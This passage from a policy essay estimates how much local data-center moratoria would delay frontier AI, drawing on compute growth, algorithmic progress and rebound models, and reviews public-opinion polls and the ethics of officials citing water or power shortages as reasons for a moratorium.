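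Sites could later become the scarcest input. The report projects that the largest training runs in 2030 will need 4,000 to 16,000 MW if power use keeps growing at its current rate. Few places could supply that much power to one campus, so a handful of refusals might then matter more than hundreds do now. A developer could still split the run between several campuses.

### How much time does a lost share of capacity cost?

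Because computing capacity is growing so fast, losing a large share of it costs less time than one might expect. Suppose capacity multiplies by g every year, and limits permanently remove a share f of it. The remaining capacity is (1 − f) times what it would have been. It reaches any given level d years late, where d is the time that growth takes to make up the missing share:

(1 − f) × g<sup>d</sup> = 1, so d = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g)

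If limits remove 30 percent of capacity and capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, the delay is ln(1/0.7) / ln(2.5) = 0.39 years, or about 4.7 months, where ln is the natural logarithm. If capacity grows fivefold a year, the delay is about 2.7 months.

Growth data suggest a value between those two. Epoch found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a trend for training compute that works out to nearly fourfold a year.

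| Share of capacity removed | Delay if g = 2.5 | Delay if g = 3.3 | Delay if g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (2,300 of 38,000 MW) | 0.8 months | 0.6 months | 0.5 months |
| 30% | 4.7 months | 3.6 months | 2.7 months |
| 45% (Goldman Sachs's upper estimate) | 7.8 months | 6.0 months | 4.5 months |

The formula assumes that nobody rebuilds the lost capacity elsewhere, that frontier AI loses the same share as everyone else, and that limits remove the same share every year without slowing the growth of the rest.

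Relocation greatly shortens the delay. If two thirds of the blocked 30 percent moved elsewhere without losing time, only 10 percent would be missing, and the delay at 2.5-fold growth would fall from 4.7 months to 1.4. More realistically, all the blocked projects might open a year late. The industry would then have 70 percent of its expected capacity, plus the delayed projects that should have opened a year earlier, which would amount to 30 / 2.5 = 12 percent. With 82 percent of its expected capacity, the industry would be 2.6 months behind.

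If local limits slowed the rate of growth itself, the delay would keep getting longer. If growth fell from 2.5-fold to twofold a year, the industry would take almost four years to reach the capacity it would otherwise have reached in three. Growth could slow in this way if more places closed to new data centers every year and developers ran out of alternatives.

Local limits would also cause longer delays if compute growth slowed for other reasons. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Epoch AI expects growth to slow because larger projects take longer to finish and investors will want to see returns before paying for the next one. If capacity grew only 1.5-fold a year, a 30 percent loss would take almost 11 months to make up.

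### Better algorithms during a one-year freeze

Companies can keep improving their algorithms while they wait for new data centers, so a one-year freeze on computing capacity delays AI by less than a year. Halving the computation an algorithm needs for the same result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

The cost of training a model equivalent to GPT-2 fell almost 600-fold in about seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Part of that came from cheaper hardware, so 2.5 probably overstates the gain from algorithms alone. Suppose algorithms and computing capacity each normally improve 2.5-fold a year, so that a company's effective compute grows 6.25-fold. If a freeze stops capacity from growing for a year, the company gets only the 2.5-fold gain from algorithms. That much progress would normally take six months, so the company ends the freeze six months behind.

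More generally, if algorithms improve by a factor of a each year, the delay is ln(g) / (ln(g) + ln(a)) years. The delay depends heavily on what happens to research during the freeze.

| Algorithmic progress | Delay from a one-year freeze |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| 2.5-fold a year, but half as fast during the freeze | 9 months |
| 2.5-fold a year throughout | 6 months |
| Twice as fast throughout (6.25-fold a year) | 4 months |

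A freeze could slow research because researchers need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which studies AI systems that help build better AI, lists limits on computing power among the best evidence against rapid acceleration. It cites research suggesting that better algorithms may require more computing power for experiments, and an argument that most algorithmic progress comes from better training data. If AI systems did more of the research, they might find improvements faster, but they would also need chips to run on.

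These calculations assume that algorithms can fully replace chips, that the freeze stops all growth in computing capacity on its first day, and that normal growth resumes when it ends. A local moratorium doesn't stop growth that quickly. Axios gives typical construction times of 12 to 18 months, so most data centers that open during a one-year pause were already under construction when it began. The gap in openings would appear about a year later. The federal freeze bill would also halt unfinished buildings, so it would come closer to stopping growth immediately.

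### Would AI progress rebound afterward?

Some people argue that a pause gains little because companies catch up quickly when it ends. They worry about a "compute overhang", in which chips accumulate during the pause and companies then use them all at once.

In Gan's model, computing power quadruples every year, but a company pauses its work on more capable AI for the first 12 months. When it resumes, it has four times as many chips but works only twice as fast as it would have at the start, because research speeds up less than in proportion to chips. Without the pause, the final stage of AI development would arrive after 18 months. Working through his equations gives about 23 months with the pause, a delay of only about five months.

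A construction freeze, by contrast, stops the growth in computing power that makes this rebound possible. In the same model, a company that resumed with no more chips than before would follow its old path a full year late, apart from anything its researchers had learned in the meantime.

Some resources could still accumulate during a moratorium. Chip factories could keep producing, investors could hold on to their money, and developers could have permit applications ready for when it ended. But stored chips lose value as newer ones arrive, and the data centers would still take more than a year to build.

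Catching up completely would also require unusually fast growth. If all new capacity were frozen for a year, an industry that normally grows 2.5-fold a year would end that year with only 40 percent of the capacity it had expected. To return to its old path within the next two years, it would have to grow almost fourfold in each. Turbines, transformers and grid connections are already scarce, so this would be difficult for the industry as a whole, though a single large company might manage it by buying capacity from others.

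Dublin and Singapore haven't seen a rebound, but they are weak evidence that one won't happen elsewhere. Dublin reopened only in December 2025, with strict conditions, and Singapore released just 280 MW in two competitions. A county that let its moratorium expire without such limits could receive many applications at once.

Gan calculates that an early 12-month pause lowers the risk of losing control of AI, even if development rebounds afterward and companies learn nothing about safety, because they later spend less time with each dangerous model. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because a more dangerous model stays in use while the company waits. The numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements. The calculation also assumes that moving twice as fast is only twice as dangerous. If the danger grows faster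 than that, even an early pause could raise the risk.

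## Is it legitimate to use resource limits for other ends?

Scattered local limits barely slow frontier AI, but if enough places adopted them, they might delay it by months. People who fear AI therefore have a reason to support moratoria that officials justify by water or electricity shortages. Such a moratorium can be legitimate if the shortage is real and would have led officials to the same decision without any concern about AI. It can't serve as a lasting cap on AI, because it has to end when the shortage does.

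### Four meanings of legitimacy

People who call a moratorium illegitimate may mean that the county had no legal authority to impose it, that officials treated the developer unfairly, that residents didn't want it, or that officials hid their real reasons. A moratorium can have some of these faults without having all of them.

Local governments get their legal authority from state law, and Virginia's doesn't let counties pause data centers even if every resident wants them to. Public support doesn't fix other legal defects either. Imperial County's supervisors voted unanimously for a pause after months of protest, but a judge struck it down.

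Fair procedure requires public notice, a hearing and the same standard for similar projects. Officials also have to be willing to change their minds if the developer answers their objections. Whether officials are honest about their reasons is the hardest to check, because a county can publish accurate water figures that had nothing to do with its decision.

Political philosophers have written about which reasons a government may give. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably be expected to accept. He applied this idea, known as public justification, mainly to basic rights and justice, but later philosophers extended it to ordinary laws.

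A water shortage is a good public reason for a moratorium because anyone can check the figures, whatever their religion or politics. The risk from advanced AI can also be a public reason, because people can argue about it with evidence, although its size is much more disputed. It is harder to use in a county ordinance because the county may lack the power to act on it, and officials may be tempted to hide that it is their reason.

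Philosophers disagree about whether people must support a law for the same reason. Gerald Gaus thought a law could be justified to different people on different grounds, so a farmer worried about the aquifer and an engineer worried about superintelligence could both properly support the same moratorium. Micah Schwartzman, in *The Sincerity of Public Reason* (2011), argues that people must believe the reasons they offer are good enough to justify the decision. An official can meet that requirement and still have other motives.

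### What the polls asked

Most Americans oppose having a data center built near them. The figures below come from Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) and press reports of four other polls: NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026), The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* and UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*.

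| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | People asked | Data centers in the question | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2–18 | Adults | For AI, in their local area | 71% |
| Annenberg | June 16–July 19 | Adult citizens | New ones in their area | 61% |
| Heatmap | August 8–13 | Registered voters | Near their home | About 75% |
| New York Times and Siena | Early September | Likely voters | For AI, anywhere in the country | 61% |
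| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos | October 9–13 | Adults | New ones in their community | 72% |
| CNBC | October 14–18 | Registered voters | For AI, within 10 miles of home | 63% |

The polls asked different people different questions, so their figures don't show a trend. Annenberg's figure may be lower than Gallup's partly because a quarter of its respondents neither supported nor opposed a local data center. For comparison, 53 percent of Gallup's respondents opposed a nuclear power plant in their area.

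In April, Gallup asked people to explain in their own words why they favored or opposed a local data center. Half of the opponents mentioned data centers' use of resources, including 18 percent who mentioned water and 18 percent energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher bills, and 16 percent mentioned pollution. Most of the remaining opposition came from concerns about AI.

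Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 185* (2026) surveyed 8,512 people in January. *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) reports that 39 percent of them thought data centers harmed the environment, 38 percent thought they raised home energy costs, and 30 percent thought they worsened life for people nearby. Only 4 to 6 percent saw a benefit on any of these points. More than half gave neither answer on each point, so many people hadn't formed a view at the start of the year.

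The New York Times and Siena poll found more concern about AI itself. TechRadar reports that 32 percent gave water or the environment as their main worry, 18 percent a general distrust or dislike of AI, and 10 percent a concern about AI regulation. A substantial minority, nearly three in ten, thus gave a reason to do with AI, but distrust of AI covers much more than fear of losing control of it.

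### Is opposition to a nearby site support for slower AI?

Many Americans want AI to slow down. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64 percent said it was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). One third of respondents in the ABC poll saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction. Most people also oppose local data centers, but this overlap alone doesn't show that one opinion causes the other.

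Annenberg's results suggest that opposition to local data centers is at least partly separate from concern about AI. Opposition rose from 49 percent in its spring survey to 61 percent in its summer survey. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country didn't change significantly (42 percent, then 39 percent), and neither did the share who wanted more AI regulation. Growing fear of AI therefore doesn't explain the rise in opposition, though some people may have connected an existing fear to data centers for the first time.

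Among heavy AI users, 29 percent expected AI to harm the country, compared with 54 percent of people who hadn't used it in the past month. But opposition to a local data center was almost the same in both groups, at 60 and 64 percent.

In CNBC's poll, 63 percent of voters opposed a nearby data center. Fifty-two percent wanted companies to pause development of advanced AI until Congress adopted safety rules, while 32 percent wanted development to continue so that the country didn't fall behind China.

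These totals don't show how many voters held both views. The share could be as low as 15 percent (63 + 52 − 100) or, if everyone who wanted an AI pause also opposed a nearby data center, as high as 52 percent. Support for a pause among opponents of a nearby site could therefore be anywhere from 24 to 83 percent. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 40 percent opposed a nearby data center but only 27 percent wanted an AI pause, so at least 13 of every 40 opponents in that group, or nearly a third, didn't want one.

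Experiments conflict on whether people have AI in mind when they judge a data center. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) describes an April survey that mentioned AI in only one of two versions of a question. National opposition was 55 percent with the mention and 51 percent without it, and local opposition was nearly the same in both versions. But people may think of AI even when a question doesn't mention it, so these small differences don't show that AI is irrelevant to them.

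*Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, used a randomized survey to compare data centers with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. It concludes that people judged the other facilities on their own drawbacks and benefits, but judged data centers by their opinion of the AI industry. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) found almost the opposite in a November 2025 survey of 1,000 people, who seemed to judge data centers much like other large industrial projects. Expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor.

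The findings may differ partly because opinion changed so much in the months between the surveys. The Salata analysis also compared only five possible effects, on electricity prices, pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. It didn't measure people's views on AI, so it couldn't have found that those views mattered. But even if the Virginia researchers are right, people who disapprove of the AI industry don't necessarily want slower progress. They might resent its wealth or secrecy and still want better AI.

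Another Virginia survey, the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), asked people who didn't support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, although 22 percent wanted more than $1 million. Answers about hypothetical offers are unreliable, but someone who opposes a data center because AI might kill everyone has little reason to settle for $10,000. Many of them therefore seem to object because of what their community would lose.

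### What people wrote on Reddit

Koyama and colleagues collected 798 Reddit posts about data centers from up to January 2026, along with 102,328 comments. An AI model classified each post as for data centers, against them, or neither. Fifty-seven percent took no position. Posts against data centers outnumbered those in favor by about 2.5 to 1 and drew 8.5 times as many comments.

The researchers then grouped the 243 posts against data centers by their arguments.

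| Theme | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use and scarcity of resources | 104 | 42.8% |
| Disputed approvals and secrecy | 83 | 34.2% |
| Political opposition, including calls for a pause | 31 | 12.8% |
| Political and corporate accountability | 20 | 8.2% |
| No clear group | 5 | 2.1% |

None of the themes is mainly about dangerous AI. The political theme comes closest because it includes posts about Bernie Sanders's call for a national pause. Those posts attracted more attention than any others against data centers, and seven that mentioned him received almost 60,000 upvotes and comments combined. A few people can therefore make the national argument very visible while most opponents write about water, electricity and secret negotiations.

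The method probably exaggerates the resource theme. The labeling rules counted any post that raised concerns about water, electricity, cost or health as opposition, even if its author only wanted better cooling. The researchers also grouped the AI model's short explanations of the posts rather than the posts themselves. Reddit users aren't a representative sample of the public, and the posts predate the Sanders bill and the AI companies' own calls for a slowdown. The secrecy theme still matters for legitimacy. About a third of the opposing posts objected to how officials and developers made decisions, and an official who hid a reason for a moratorium would be doing what those residents complain about.

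### Four ways of mixing the reasons

Suppose a county can spare 1 million gallons of water on the hottest day of the year, and a 200 MW campus would need 1.5 million. The county adopts a one-year moratorium. Six months later the developer switches to dry cooling, which cuts the campus's need to 50,000 gallons, and the grid has enough power for the new design. How officials respond to that design is good evidence of why they adopted the moratorium.

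An official might support a data center moratorium because of water use and also welcome slower AI. Officials often like the side effects of decisions they make for other reasons. If she would also refuse a food-processing plant that needed 1.5 million gallons, and would support the data center campus once it needed only 50,000, her opinion of AI doesn't change the outcome, so it doesn't make the moratorium dishonest.

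Her hopes could bias her judgment. She might demand a larger safety margin from the data center than from the food plant without noticing. The county can guard against this by having its water utility calculate peak demand and apply the same reserve to every large customer.

Suppose an official votes against a data center because of AI risk but cites its water use. If the developer redesigns it to use less water, he looks for another objection. The hearing was never fair, because nothing the developer said about water could have changed his vote, and the developer may have paid for an expensive redesign for no reason. Residents who supported the moratorium to protect their wells didn't agree to its use against AI. A court might also treat the water findings as a pretext.

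Immanuel Kant argued in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a plan affecting other people's rights is wrong if it can succeed only while its author keeps it secret. This official's plan fails this test, because the developer could easily answer it if the official admitted that water wasn't the issue.

He might reply that preventing human extinction matters more than candor in a zoning hearing. If one deception could prevent extinction, his argument would be hard to answer. But one county has very little effect. Permanently blocking a 200 MW campus would remove about 0.5 percent of the capacity due to open in 2027. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, that is a delay of about two days, or less if the campus moves elsewhere.

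If the deception became public, developers could also use it to cast doubt on honest water claims in neighboring counties. And an official who thought the country had to beat China in AI could use the same excuse for hiding a real water shortage to get a data center campus approved.

**An ordinance states both reasons.** Everyone can see what the county is trying to do, and residents can support it for either reason. This arrangement best fits Gaus's view. Stating both reasons may lose some support from people who worry about water but like AI, and it gives a developer's lawyers a finding about AI to challenge.

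The county can reduce the legal risk by writing rules that water concerns alone could justify. For example, the limit could be set in gallons a day, apply to all large users, and exempt a campus that solves its water problem. The moratorium would then no longer apply to the project once the developer submits the dry-cooled design. If the county wanted to keep blocking the project, it would have to say openly that AI was now its only reason.

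**A county gives only AI as its reason.** This is completely honest and may be popular. VanderHart (2026) reports that two-thirds of Oregon voters supported temporarily blocking new data centers that assist AI. But the county has the weakest legal authority here, because zoning powers concern the use of land. The proposed clause on untested models has the same problem. The ordinance would also impose a real cost on the landowner and the developer for a delay of about two days. A county that wants to take a position on AI could pass a resolution asking Congress to act without restricting anyone's land.

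### A shortage can end while the danger remains

The main argument against using resource limits to slow AI is that the limits would end whether or not anybody had learned to control advanced AI. This holds even if everyone involved is honest. A county that limits data centers because water is short has no reason to continue once there is enough water. Dry cooling, a new treatment plant or a stronger power line can end a shortage without making AI any safer.

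Justifying a lasting cap by a resource shortage also creates a bad incentive, because anyone who wants to keep the cap has a reason to vote against the treatment plant or power line that would end the shortage. The AI policy would then leave residents with higher water rates or a less reliable grid, the problems they wanted the moratorium to solve.

Some shortages, like the one on Amsterdam's grid, last a long time, so a resource limit can legitimately last a long time too. A county with a similar shortage could refuse data centers for years without using the shortage as a pretext. But it would have to allow any project that solved the problem by its own means.

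The length of a rule matters less than what triggers it. Only another public vote can reverse the ten-year Kansas ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic. Yet a campus needing 50,000 gallons would be legal from the first day. By contrast, if a county adopted a permanent 25 MW limit because of a weak grid, the limit would still apply after the utility had strengthened the grid, or to a campus with its own power plant. The county would then need another reason to justify the limit.

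### Could a pause buy time for national rules?

Supporters of slower AI can reply that they need only a year or two for Congress to write AI rules openly, not a lasting county cap, and that a moratorium over genuine water and power shortages could provide that time. This avoids the objection about lapsing, because the local limit would not have to outlast the shortages. It also fits public opinion fairly well, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

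The plan depends on Congress acting before the pauses end. Brookings notes that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has called for a national moratorium. But Trump opposes slowing AI and can veto legislation from the incoming Democratic Congress until January 2029. A typical one-year pause adopted in November 2026 would expire about 14 months before that. Extending it to wait for a new president would no longer be a response to the shortage if the shortage had ended.

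Local pauses also end on different dates, and few of them affect a frontier campus. Even if limits removed 30 percent of new capacity and none of it moved elsewhere, the delay would be about 3.6 months at the recent growth rate. Congress usually takes longer than that to pass a major law. The pauses may be more useful for showing Congress that voters are unhappy, but then officials should report accurately what voters are unhappy about, and not present a vote to protect an aquifer as support for federal approval of AI models.

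The plan therefore works best with modest expectations. A county can pause data centers for as long as it has a real problem to solve, and AI safety campaigners can use the attention to argue openly for national rules. Counties would have no reason to extend a pause just because Congress had not yet passed those rules.

### Should one county decide a national question?

Critics of local moratoria argue that AI affects the whole country, so the residents of one county shouldn't decide how fast it develops. Defenders reply that the county is deciding only what happens to its own land and water, and that companies can still build elsewhere.

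The defenders' reply is convincing if water is the real reason. Every large factory or housing project has some effect elsewhere, and nobody expects a national vote before a town refuses one. The reply is much less convincing if the county's aim is to slow AI. The county would then be trying to change what people everywhere can use, so it couldn't claim its decision was purely local.

Under a common democratic principle, people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Neighbors of a data center have a strong claim on this basis, because they live with the noise, the water use and the new power lines. But Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle, taken literally, would give nearly everyone in the world a say in nearly everything. Advanced AI comes close to being a case where everyone is affected. If it could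 cause human extinction, people everywhere have an equal stake in it, and a county board represents very few of them.

That argument also applies to approving data centers. A county that welcomes a 1,000 MW campus may help create a system that affects the whole world, and it doesn't ask the world's permission either. Critics who object only to refusals would need to explain the difference. The federal government remains free to regulate AI after either decision, and after a refusal it can also support data centers elsewhere, so its power to regulate later doesn't justify objecting only to refusals.

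Only 8 percent of data center opponents live near one, according to Fortune's *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally* (2026). The rest may still have a stake, since wholesale electricity prices spread across a region. But that stake gives them a better claim to influence a state regulator than to influence a distant county's zoning board.

Many people don't see the question as purely local. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) surveyed 2,187 people in March about bans at different levels of government. Thirty-five percent supported a national ban, 46 percent supported a national or state ban, and 52 percent supported a ban at the national, state or county level. Two thirds of the people who wanted a ban at some level therefore wanted a national one. But 45 percent of all respondents were unsure about a national ban, and about 10 percent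 supported a ban at some level and also supported a data center in their own county. These answers give Congress a reason to debate the issue but not a clear mandate.

A national decision could also go against the people who want slower AI. The Trump administration has promoted data centers on federal land partly to get around state and local opposition, according to American Journal News. Anyone who thinks AI policy is too important to leave to one county has to accept that Congress might choose to build faster. Even then, the county would have a fair claim to its water and could reasonably ask the developer to fix the shortage before the campus opened.
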